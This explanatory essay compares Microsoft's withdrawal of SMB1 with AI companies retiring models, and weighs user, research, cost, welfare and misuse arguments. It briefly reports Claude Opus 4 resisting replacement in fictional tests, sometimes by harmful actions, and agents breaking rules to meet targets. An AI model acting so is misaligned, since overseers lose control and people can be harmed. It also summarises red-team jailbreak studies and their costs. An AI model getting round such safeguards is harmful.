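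Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences, but did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a guide for users switching models.

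The safety argument rests on tests with fictional scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, usually by acceptable means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left no other option. Anthropic trains its models to respond better to such situations, and also hopes that retiring them more gently will give them less reason to resist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees, arguing in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that future models will learn how companies treated earlier ones and form expectations from it.

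The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the arguments about users and research but rejects this one. In *On model weight preservation*, he says that if people must adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have released it. This is a good objection to relying on preservation for safety, but it is less persuasive as a reason to delete the weights of models that companies have already released, since storing them costs little.

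The welfare argument is the most disputed. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have any moral status and describes its measures as precautions. Simon Willison, a software developer whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismissed the idea that a model could have morally relevant preferences about its retirement, but strongly supported archiving the weights. Mowshowitz takes the question seriously but doubts that interviews by Anthropic's staff can settle it, because a model's answers depend so much on who asks and how.

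Häggström worries most about a model that turns out, after release, to be very good at something like designing biological weapons. Someone might steal the stored weights, so destroying them could be safest, but Anthropic's promise to preserve them makes no exception for this. The risk is much smaller for most old models, and one of Häggström's readers suggested storing even a dangerous model offline for a fixed time so that safety researchers could study it.

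### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available. It announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying users of its claude.ai chat service could still use the model, and that developers could request API access, which it said it would grant "liberally". Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users were fond of it and researchers found it interesting. In a retirement interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings", and Anthropic later gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them.

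Opus 3 is now much like SMB1 in Windows, since most people will never come across it but those who want it can still get it. Microsoft kept SMB1 reluctantly for people with old equipment and urged them to stop using it, whereas Anthropic kept Opus 3 because people liked it and encouraged them to apply for access. Anthropic also did not design the arrangement to prevent misuse, since a subscription is enough for access in the chat service, though it can turn down a developer's request.

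Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. It has retired seven more since then, and its list of retirements shows no similar access to any of them. Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

### What it costs to keep a model running

Anthropic says it doesn't keep every old model available because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. On that estimate, ten models cost about ten times as much as one, even if hardly anyone uses most of them. According to Mowshowitz, engineers have to keep each old model compatible with the company's changing systems, and the company must also either leave computers waiting with the model loaded or load it when a request arrives, which is slow and also expensive.

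Microsoft never had to pay for the machines that ran SMB1, but an AI company has to pay for the machines that run its old models, so keeping them available to everyone indefinitely is hard to justify. Cost is a weaker objection to limited access. Neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz gives a figure for the cost, but Mowshowitz thinks companies should keep their major models available despite it, if necessary at a higher price and a lower speed.

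Customers already pay more for some old models. In late 2025, developers paid twice as much for text sent to GPT-4o as for text sent to GPT-5.1. A business might accept a higher price, or the dedicated capacity that OpenAI offers some developers after a shutdown, but neither is likely to suit someone who pays monthly for ChatGPT or a student checking an old paper.

Some GPT-4o supporters want OpenAI to publish the model's weights, which would spare the company the expense of keeping it available. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a campaigner called BlueBeba made this request on 7 October. BlueBeba did not want the training data or methods, and compared the request to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. Mowshowitz, writing about similar demands to Anthropic, objects that published weights would reveal trade secrets. Publication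 would also be the worst option for preventing misuse, because OpenAI could no longer filter requests, check users or withdraw the model.

### What the SMB1 holdouts wanted

The people still using SMB1 and those who wanted GPT-4o back were probably both small minorities by the end, and both groups lost something that still worked for them. The owner of an old scanner and the person with the creative business had each arranged their work around a product that somebody else controlled, and either might learn of the change only when it took effect. Microsoft and OpenAI both let users return to the old product, though OpenAI did so only after protests and later ended that access.

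People who kept using SMB1 wanted their scanners and network drives to work and had no particular attachment to the protocol, so new firmware or a new device could fully satisfy them. Similarly, people who used GPT-4o for work would probably accept a successor that did the job as well. But even a better model might not satisfy someone attached to GPT-4o as a companion, because it would still be a different model.

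Researchers need the exact version of a model, faults included, so extra time to switch does not help them. Somebody checking a 2024 paper in 2030 will need access with no end date, though a slow service with a few approved accounts might be enough.

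## Are older models easier to misuse than newer ones?

The safety case for switching off old models assumes that they are more dangerous than their replacements. SMB1 was, because it had weaker protections and an intruder who got in through it could do as much damage as one who got in another way. The danger from an AI model depends partly on its readiness, meaning how easily a user can get it to help with something harmful. It also depends on what researchers call uplift, which is how much the model's help adds to what the user could do without it.

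An old model can have the worse readiness and the smaller uplift, as in this invented example:

| | Readiness: harmful requests it helps with | Uplift: what its help adds to the user's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 in 100 | 1 percentage point |
| New model | 5 in 100 | 20 percentage points |

The old model helps 60% of the time and its help adds 1 percentage point, while the new model helps 5% of the time and its help adds 20 points. For a user who asks once, the old model adds 0.6 of a point on average and the new one adds a full point, so the new model is more dangerous. If the new model's help added only 10 points, its average would fall to half a point and the old model would be more dangerous. A user who keeps trying until the new model helps gets all 20 points.

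A company that retires the old model will still sell the new one, so retirement prevents only the harm that people could do with the old model but not with the new one. In the example, those are the people the new model refuses to help, and the old model barely improves their chances of succeeding. That may be typical of difficult projects such as building a weapon. But an old model can probably write a convincing scam email almost as well as a new one, so for that kind of misuse it matters a great deal which of them refuses.

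Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, which it said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This makes sense if the older model's lower ability outweighs any weakness in its safeguards.

### How hard the systems are to break

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has experts attack leading AI systems to test them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a way around a system's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. On biological misuse, they broke the older system in ten minutes with a weakness that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and they had to invent a new attack.

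This is the strongest evidence that older systems are easier to misuse, but it covers only two systems. The institute did not name them or say whether the same company made both. It also chose a subject that companies defend especially well, and found much less progress on others. Its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

How easy a system was to misuse depended less on its age than on how much effort its maker had put into protecting it. Some very recent systems could be broken with basic, widely known attacks, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable systems were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

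The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI found that models on the market at the same time differed widely in how much they cost to jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. Finding one that worked in every field cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

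FAR.AI did not compare these models with their predecessors. But if current models differ by a factor of more than a hundred, a careful company's old model could well be harder to misuse than a careless company's new one. Someone whose request the careful company refuses can also go to the careless one, regardless of which versions either has retired.

### Older and newer versions from the same company

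Comparing models from one company shows the effect of age more clearly, and the results show no steady improvement. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with software that searched for successful attacks. The attacks worked 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. The search ran only three times per model, and the results for Gemma 2 varied widely, but Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 every time. Progress also varied by subject. The first three generations were weakest on cybercrime, and that weakness nearly disappeared in Gemma 4, which still did poorly on misinformation.

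In the same study, an attack that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. This is a modest point in favour of retirement, because someone who has learned to misuse an old hosted model may lose most of that work when the company shuts it down, even if the new model is no safer.

On at least one test, a newer OpenAI model did worse than an older one. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) measured how often models gave harmful responses when the user supplied harmful material as part of an ordinary task. The rate was 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22% for GPT-4 Turbo and 36% for the much newer GPT-5.2. By this measure, customers who moved to GPT-5.2 got a safer model if they came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not if they came from GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 Turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026 and recommended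 GPT-5.6 Sol, not GPT-5.2, as the substitute, so these comparisons don't quite match the move its customers have had to make.

Refusal rates can be a misleading measure of how easy a model is to misuse. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared an older and a newer release from each of four model families. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused more. A model that refuses less may be easier to misuse, or it may have learned to answer safely questions that its predecessor refused. The researchers therefore looked at refusals separately from the harmfulness of the answers.

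A model can also change a lot while keeping the same name. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether three releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would try to persuade people of harmful things: previews from March and May 2025, and the finished model from June. The rate of attempts went up and down between releases, but on some of the most extreme topics it was about 50 percentage points lower for the finished model than for the previews. On those topics, a preview only three months old was far easier to misuse in this way than the model that replaced it, which supports the short notice companies give before retiring previews.

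Research on a related problem also found uneven progress. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would break rules, without being asked to, to meet a performance target. Of nine models compared with their predecessors, five had improved and four had got worse. The study measured how models behave under pressure, so it is only indirect evidence of how they respond to a user who means harm.

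### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report of test results, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, compares that model with three others released that summer. One test measured how often the models helped with harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. Another measured hacking ability by having models try to build working exploits against the Firefox browser. Anthropic ran this second test on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which are Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

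| Model, in order of release | Harmful requests it helped with through the API | Harmful requests it helped with on claude.ai | Working exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 221 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | Not given |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 131 |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 245 |

Through the API, each model did slightly worse than the one before it, and Fable 5.1 helped with harmful requests about 1.7 times as often as Fable 5. Anthropic traced most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the request and then give practical details meant to make drug use less dangerous. Anthropic grades this test strictly, so it counted many of these answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the best result of the four models,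 so the extra failures may be partly a tradeoff for fewer mistaken refusals.

Fable 5.1 did as well as Fable 5 on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions to every conversation. Customers who build products on the API have to write their own safety instructions and may write none. An old model may therefore be easier to misuse through the API than on claude.ai.

Anthropic ran the harmful-request tests without the filters it normally places around its models, so real users would probably get fewer harmful answers. One outside company spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's protections against hacking and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions its testers produced a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw, but each time they needed a second, less capable model to supply the critical parts. An older model with weaker safeguards could supply those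 parts. Anthropic expected that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which would mean the newest model added little.

Results in other system cards are also mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 behaved much like earlier models overall but did worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it said it had largely addressed through the instructions on claude.ai. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4.6 and tended to raise concerns about a request earlier in the conversation.

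OpenAI reports clearer progress, describing GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. But with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Although its safeguards fail less often, each failure could do more harm. OpenAI strengthened its protections for that reason, but we can't tell whether Astra is safer to have on the market than Sol just from knowing that failures are rarer and potentially more harmful.

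### Claude Sonnet 4 and the missing classifiers

The AI researcher Neil Chowdhury reportedly said in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4 lacked the classifiers Anthropic uses on newer models. This was probably true when Anthropic released the model a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* quotes the company as having ruled out that Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3, a stricter set of protections that includes classifiers for requests about biological and other weapons. Anthropic could have added classifiers after the release.

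Without these classifiers, Sonnet 4 would have had to rely mainly on its training to refuse dangerous requests, which could have made it much easier to misuse. In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

But Sonnet 4 went without ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic thought it would be less useful to someone dangerous, not because of its age. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the same day and applied ASL-3 safeguards to it, because Opus 4 was more capable and the company could not rule out that it would give meaningful help with such weapons. Sonnet 4 resembles the old model in the invented example, with poor readiness and low uplift. Whether it was safe to leave on the market depends on whether Anthropic judged the uplift correctly.

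### What newer models can do

Models' abilities have risen much more consistently than their resistance to misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and half of them two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. The length of the hacking tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

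Models improved similarly in biology. In 2022 they scored well below people with PhDs on the institute's open-ended biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than those people. On average, an older model is therefore less useful to someone who wants to misuse it than a newer one, and the difference grows with the number of years between them.

A model's release date is still a poor guide to what it can do. Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5 but built working exploits in 52% of attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also described Sonnet 5 as significantly less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, which it had released three weeks earlier. Companies keep releasing smaller, cheaper models alongside their strongest ones, so retiring the oldest model will not always remove the weakest.

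Some scores have also stopped rising. On a virology test that includes images, Anthropic reported 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, 0.59 for Mythos 5 and 0.55 for Opus 5, all far above the experts' average of 0.22. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on an earlier version of the test, so these differences probably mean little. Biology specialists who tried to misuse both Mythos models during safety testing rated Mythos 5.1 no more useful than Mythos 5.

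Where ability has levelled off like this, an older model can help as much as a newer one, so which is easier to misuse depends on how readily each complies with harmful requests. GPT-3.5 could not do much, so it is reasonable to worry little about it. Some of the models that companies will retire in 2027 and 2028 already outscore experts on tests like this one, so a weakness in their safeguards will matter more.

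An old model can become more capable after its release, because programmers build better software around it. The UK AI Security Institute improved the tools and instructions it gave one leading model, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A company that decides at launch that a model needs few safeguards should check that decision again while the model is still on sale.

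### A trial with 153 novices

Test scores measure what a model knows, but uplift also depends on what a person can do with its answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, so that kind of safeguard interfered little with the measurement of uplift.

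Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete all three, though it may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

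So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the completion rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warned against treating the result as a worst case, because more skilled users and newer models might do better.

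The UK AI Security Institute found a much larger effect on a narrower task. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. The results are compatible, since planning an experiment mostly takes knowledge, while carrying one out also takes practical skill. The two groups of researchers disagree about whether heavier use helps. In the institute's laboratory studies, novices who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells.

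The trial is especially relevant to retirement because its models are now old. They included o3, which OpenAI is about to shut down. Retiring models of that generation would probably take away a modest advantage at most from a novice in a biology laboratory. The trial did not compare generations, so it can't show how much more a 2026 model would help.

### Malware that used the Assistants API

In July 2025 Microsoft's security staff investigated a break-in at an organisation where intruders, probably spies, had gone unnoticed for months. They found a backdoor, a hidden program that lets outsiders control a computer, and named it SesameOp. Microsoft (2025) reported that November that the program received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, which by then was due to close.

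This case superficially resembles SMB1 on a smaller scale, with attackers exploiting an outdated interface that its maker had already decided to close. The dates partly fit, because OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to close the Assistants API in 2026. But it did not formally notify developers until 26 August 2025, about a month after Microsoft found the malware.

The interface's age does not seem to have helped the attackers. Microsoft found no vulnerability in it, and the malware used its normal features to pass messages back and forth. The account behind the malware had made only limited API calls and had not used any of OpenAI's models, so the attack did not depend on weak safeguards or a model's abilities. OpenAI had promised to bring all the old interface's features to its replacement, the Responses API, so the attackers could presumably have used that instead.

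WannaCry exploited SMB1 itself, but SesameOp relied on an OpenAI account and its key. OpenAI disabled both, which cut off the attackers without affecting anyone else. Closing the Assistants API immediately would have broken many honest customers' products and probably sent the attackers to another service.

Nobody appears to have published a case of attackers choosing an old AI model because its safeguards were weaker. Such cases may exist, but outsiders would struggle to spot them because usually only the provider can see which version a customer used. A provider could help settle the question by publishing how often it bans accounts for misusing each version and how much ordinary use each version gets.

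## What stays in use after a withdrawal

A new default protects only the systems that receive it. Microsoft's change did not protect Windows 7, which most of the infected NHS devices ran, and it left some upgraded Windows 10 computers unchanged. The safety gained from the withdrawal therefore depends on how many older systems stayed in use with SMB1 on, a number security companies have tried to measure. When a developer retires an AI model, the effect similarly depends largely on where people can still use it.

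### Counting machines from outside

Most of the figures come from scans of the public internet. The scanner tries port 445, the numbered channel SMB uses, at a vast number of addresses and records what answers. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, has tracked SMB this way since 2013 and published *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* a month after the outbreak. The security company Rapid7 published one count within days of the outbreak and another three years later in *NICER Protocol Deep Dive*. *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) used Shodan's data to look for machines that still had the flaw WannaCry exploited. ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, looked inside its customers' networks instead, and ITPro reported the results in *Over two-thirds of companies still run software with WannaCry flaw*.

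| Date | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Rapid7 | Devices exposing SMB to the internet | Over 1 million, of which over 800,000 ran Windows |
| June 2017 | Shodan | SMB services exposed to the internet | 2,306,820, of which 96% supported SMB1 and 91,081 had the WannaCry flaw |
| 2020 | Rapid7 | Machines exposing any version of SMB | 593,749 |
| January to March 2021 | ExtraHop, in ITPro | Customers with SMB1 devices on their networks | 88% had at least one, 67% had more than ten and 31% had more than 100 |
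| July 2022 | Kopriva | Exposed machines with the WannaCry flaw | 5,565 |

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be read as a trend. Only Shodan and ExtraHop measured SMB1 itself. Rapid7's total for 2020 includes machines that would have refused an SMB1 connection, while Kopriva's leaves out every patched machine, even those with SMB1 still on.

Scans from the same period also gave different totals. Shodan's total for June 2017 was about twice what Rapid7 had found a few weeks earlier. SecurityWeek's *Millions of Devices Remain Exposed via SMB, Telnet Ports* cites a separate Rapid7 report from that year with a much higher figure of 5.5 million machines with the SMB port open. Rapid7 could confirm only 800,000 of those as Windows systems. An open port is poor evidence that SMB is running, because 3.2 million devices also answered when Rapid7 tried two ports that no well-known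 service uses.

The same problem affects later years. Around May 2019, Verdict reported that Shodan's data showed almost a million machines still using SMB1. Rapid7's figures imply that it found only about 707,000 exposed machines that year, counting every version of SMB. Comparing Shodan's figure with Rapid7's total for 2020 would show a steep fall, but the change of scanner might account for most of it.

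In June 2017, almost every exposed SMB service accepted SMB1, but only about 4% had the flaw that WannaCry exploited. Most of the others had Microsoft's patch or ran software, such as Samba, that did not contain Microsoft's code.

Recent worldwide counts of SMB1 are scarce. The *Accessible SMB Report* from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet, lists only one SMB version per machine. A machine that reports SMB 2.1 may also accept SMB1, so this data would probably understate how many machines still support the old protocol.

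### Behind the firewall

Most companies block port 445 where their network meets the internet, so a scan from outside can't detect the computers inside that still use SMB1. Dark Reading's *Vulnerable Protocols Leave Firms Open to Further Compromises* reports that only eight of the 350 large British companies in the FTSE 350 index exposed SMB to the internet, while two-thirds of the companies ExtraHop studied had SMB1 traffic from ten or more devices on their internal networks. The two groups of companies were different, but the gap is so wide that firewalls probably explain most of it.

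Large companies that exposed SMB usually hadn't maintained the servers. Rapid7 (2021) found 190 such servers at 53 of the Fortune 500, and all 190 supported SMB1, more than three years after Windows stopped installing it by default. A few companies owned most of the servers. Rapid7 also found a late-2007 release of Samba running on an older port that SMB once used.

Machines behind a firewall matter as much as exposed ones when a worm is spreading, so a low count from an internet scan doesn't rule out a serious problem. WannaCry first reached unpatched devices connected directly to the internet, then spread to others behind the same firewall. One expert in Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem* thought that EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used, might no longer work well on internet-facing servers, but that it certainly did "once an attacker gets inside a network".

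ExtraHop's figures come closest to measuring that problem, but they have limits. The company analysed anonymised data from an unspecified number of customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Four Years On*. The customers had all bought a monitoring product, so they may have been larger or more careful than most companies. ExtraHop also had a commercial interest in finding security problems. And a company with a single SMB1 device might be keeping it so that staff can practise attacks.

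A device can have the WannaCry patch and still use SMB1, so ITPro was wrong to describe the results as showing that two-thirds of companies had not patched the flaw. The results also don't distinguish a scanner on an isolated network from one that every computer in the building can reach. Ted Driggs, ExtraHop's head of product, explained that moving off SMB1 can cause outages, and that many companies would rather contain it than take that risk. A company that had contained SMB1 well would still be counted in ExtraHop's 88%.

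### Patches, blocked ports and new computers

The number of exposed machines with the WannaCry flaw fell by 94% between Shodan's count in 2017 and Kopriva's in 2022. This drop can't be credited to the new default, because a machine leaves the count as soon as its owner installs the patch, whether or not SMB1 is on. Some of the 5,565 machines that remained were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to look vulnerable and attract attacks. Kopriva thought these made up less than half.

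Some of the improvement came before the default changed. Shodan's scans initially found about 100,000 machines infected with DoublePulsar, a backdoor that attackers installed with the leaked code. By June 2017, a month after WannaCry and four months before the Windows 10 release that changed the default, the number had fallen to 16,206. The total number of exposed SMB services also dropped after the outbreak, but was rising again by June.

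Exposure fell by 16% between 2019 and 2020, and Rapid7 gave internet providers most of the credit. When a provider blocks port 445, a customer's computer is safer, because a worm on the internet can no longer reach it that way. The computer also disappears from the scan, even though it still runs SMB1.

The new default works mainly through replacement. When somebody replaces a Windows 7 computer, SMB1 goes with the old machine. Rapid7's data suggests that this matters, because most of the exposed Windows machines had the network names that Windows assigns automatically, and 204,014 of them were in "WORKGROUP". Rapid7 concluded that people had installed these machines with no special care and had exposed them by accident. Nobody had decided that they needed SMB1, so the Windows default at installation determined whether it was on. Shodan likewise attributed its 96% to most products coming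 with SMB1 on.

Microsoft's new default could not affect all of the exposed machines. In 2020 about 29% of them ran Samba, whose developers had changed their own default less than a year earlier, and more than 10,000 were QNAP network drives. Half ran Windows Server, which organisations often keep for many years before upgrading.

None of these counts compares similar machines installed shortly before and shortly after the default changed, so they can't isolate its effect. The default probably kept many new computers from adding to the problem. For machines already in service, patches and blocked ports are much more likely explanations, but they didn't protect everyone. ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* reported that one set of WannaCry detections fell from 233,000 in 2020 to 100,000 in 2021, which was still far more than for any other ransomware.

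Rapid7 also found a hint that a company can protect its customers when it runs the machines itself. Its honeypots received about 1.5 million connections that used EternalBlue from computers rented out by the cloud company DigitalOcean. Computers on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, made about 8 million connections, but not with that exploit. Rapid7 suspected that Microsoft made sure the machines it offered already had the patch, whereas DigitalOcean left patching to its customers. If so, Azure's customers were much safer than DigitalOcean's without having done anything.

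### Retired models on other companies' clouds

An AI company has even more control over a model that it hosts itself, but less when other companies sell the model too. Anthropic says that its retirement dates cover its own API and several services on other companies' clouds, including Microsoft's, but not Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages. Amazon and Google decide when to retire models on those services, and they have often kept them longer. For example, Google gave existing users of Claude Haiku 3 four months more than Anthropic did, according to Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations*.

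Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models and can retire them earlier or later than OpenAI does. The table uses the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026 and a separate one for Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies.

| Model | Developer's own shutdown date | Shutdown date elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026, AWS in Canada | 16 months later |
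| Claude Sonnet 3.5, first version | 28 October 2025 | 13 November 2026, AWS in parts of Asia | Over 12 months later |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 27 November 2026, AWS in Canada | 7 months later |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026, AWS | 4 months later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027, AWS | 4 months later |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027, Microsoft | 2 months later |
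| GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026, Microsoft | 3 months earlier |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027, Azure Government | 9 months later |

A model can therefore stay in use after the retirement date its developer announces. Claude Sonnet 4, which reportedly lacked the classifiers on Anthropic's newer models, remained available through AWS for four months after Anthropic shut it down. This probably did little harm, given that Anthropic thought the model would be of limited use to someone dangerous. But if a company retires a model because of misuse, the people misusing it could move to whichever cloud retires it last.

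Contracts can prevent this. AWS says OpenAI's recent model GPT-6.1 Sol is subject to OpenAI's own retirement terms on Bedrock, including the exception for safety and compliance. By contrast, AWS promised to keep models launched on Bedrock before September 2026 for at least twelve months and to give at least six months' notice before removing one.

Cloud companies also have a commercial reason to keep old models. As OpenAI wound down fine-tuning, Microsoft advertised that it would soon be the only provider still fine-tuning GPT-4o, and invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data. By June 2026, Microsoft had postponed the retirement of the fine-tuned versions from March to October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI's shutdown date.

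Samba's position with SMB1 was similar to that of these cloud companies. Its developers supported the protocol on their own timetable and changed their default nearly two years after Microsoft did. Microsoft could not prevent this because Samba was independent software, whereas an AI developer can negotiate terms before it lets another company host its model. The cloud company can also filter requests and close accounts for as long as it offers the model, so a late shutdown date delays the withdrawal but leaves the model under the company's control.

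### Private arrangements and stored weights

Some customers can keep using a model after its last public date, through OpenAI's dedicated capacity or the private arrangements AWS allows. The nearest equivalent for SMB1 is the separate package Microsoft plans to offer once it deletes the code. Both serve a few customers whose systems would otherwise stop working.

The two cases differ in who knows about the remaining use. Microsoft will have little idea what people do with SMB1 after they install the package, but OpenAI will know exactly which customers still have the old model and can write conditions into their contracts. OpenAI lists no safety conditions for these deals, though it may well impose some in private. Outsiders can't tell how many customers have such a deal, so they would struggle to say whether an old model had gone out of use or had only been taken off the price list.

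A company can also keep a retired model's weights after ending all public access. Anthropic preserves the weights of all its retired models but has kept only Claude Opus 3 available. Stored weights are a little like the SMB1 code that remains in Windows while the protocol is off. However, any administrator can turn SMB1 back on, while only Anthropic can put a stored model back into service. While a model is in storage, the remaining danger is theft, which worried Häggström.

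### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model. Meta, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, among other companies, publish the weights of new models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When a cloud service retires one of these models, it withdraws only its own copy. AWS removed the largest version of Llama 3.1 from Bedrock in July 2026 and plans to stop hosting Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1 on 30 March 2027. People who have downloaded these models can keep running them and share copies, and the smallest models will run on a good home computer.

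xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes weights at the other end of a model's life. It released Grok 1 in 2024. In August 2025 it put Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes this as a pattern in which xAI publishes the previous generation once a newer one is stable.

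Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would release the weights of Grok 3 next, in about six months, as Jiang reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. In February 2026, when the six months were up, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would release it. It is unclear whether xAI has done so since. Microsoft stopped offering Grok 3 on its cloud on 1 May 2026, so if xAI does release the weights, anyone who can run the model will be able to get it even though one of its hosts has already retired it. SMB1, by contrast, only became harder to get over time.

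OpenAI has also published weights, but its gpt-oss models, which Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* mentions alongside xAI's release, were new when OpenAI published them in August 2025. OpenAI could decide before release whether they were safe to give away. A developer that publishes an old commercial model may have trained it on the assumption that the developer's own filters and account checks would always be in place.

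xAI put some conditions on Grok 2.5. Research and non-commercial use are free, commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and nobody may use it to train other large AI models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* (The Decoder uses both version numbers for the model). A licence like this can deter a business that fears a lawsuit. It is unlikely to stop a criminal who runs the model in private.

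The model's size is a more practical obstacle. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* puts it at about 500 gigabytes, and a full installation needs eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each. Most people could not run it at home, though a company, a government or anyone willing to rent the hardware could. The obstacle is also temporary, because hardware gets cheaper while the files stay the same.

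Published weights are most like the computers still running SMB1 after Microsoft changed the default. In both cases the maker had handed over a working copy and could not switch it off. But Microsoft could still send a patch to a Windows 7 machine, and internet providers could block the port. xAI can publish a safer version of Grok 2.5, but nobody has to use it, and someone who runs a model on their own hardware sends no requests that a provider could filter. xAI could also remove the files from Hugging Face, which would stop downloads from there but would not affect existing copies.

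The risk from SMB1 shrank as fewer computers ran it. A worm needs many vulnerable machines to spread, so each computer that somebody patched, replaced or put behind a firewall made the rest a little safer. Most people who download an old AI model will probably move on to better ones too, but that protects much less against misuse, because a person needs only one copy to misuse the model.
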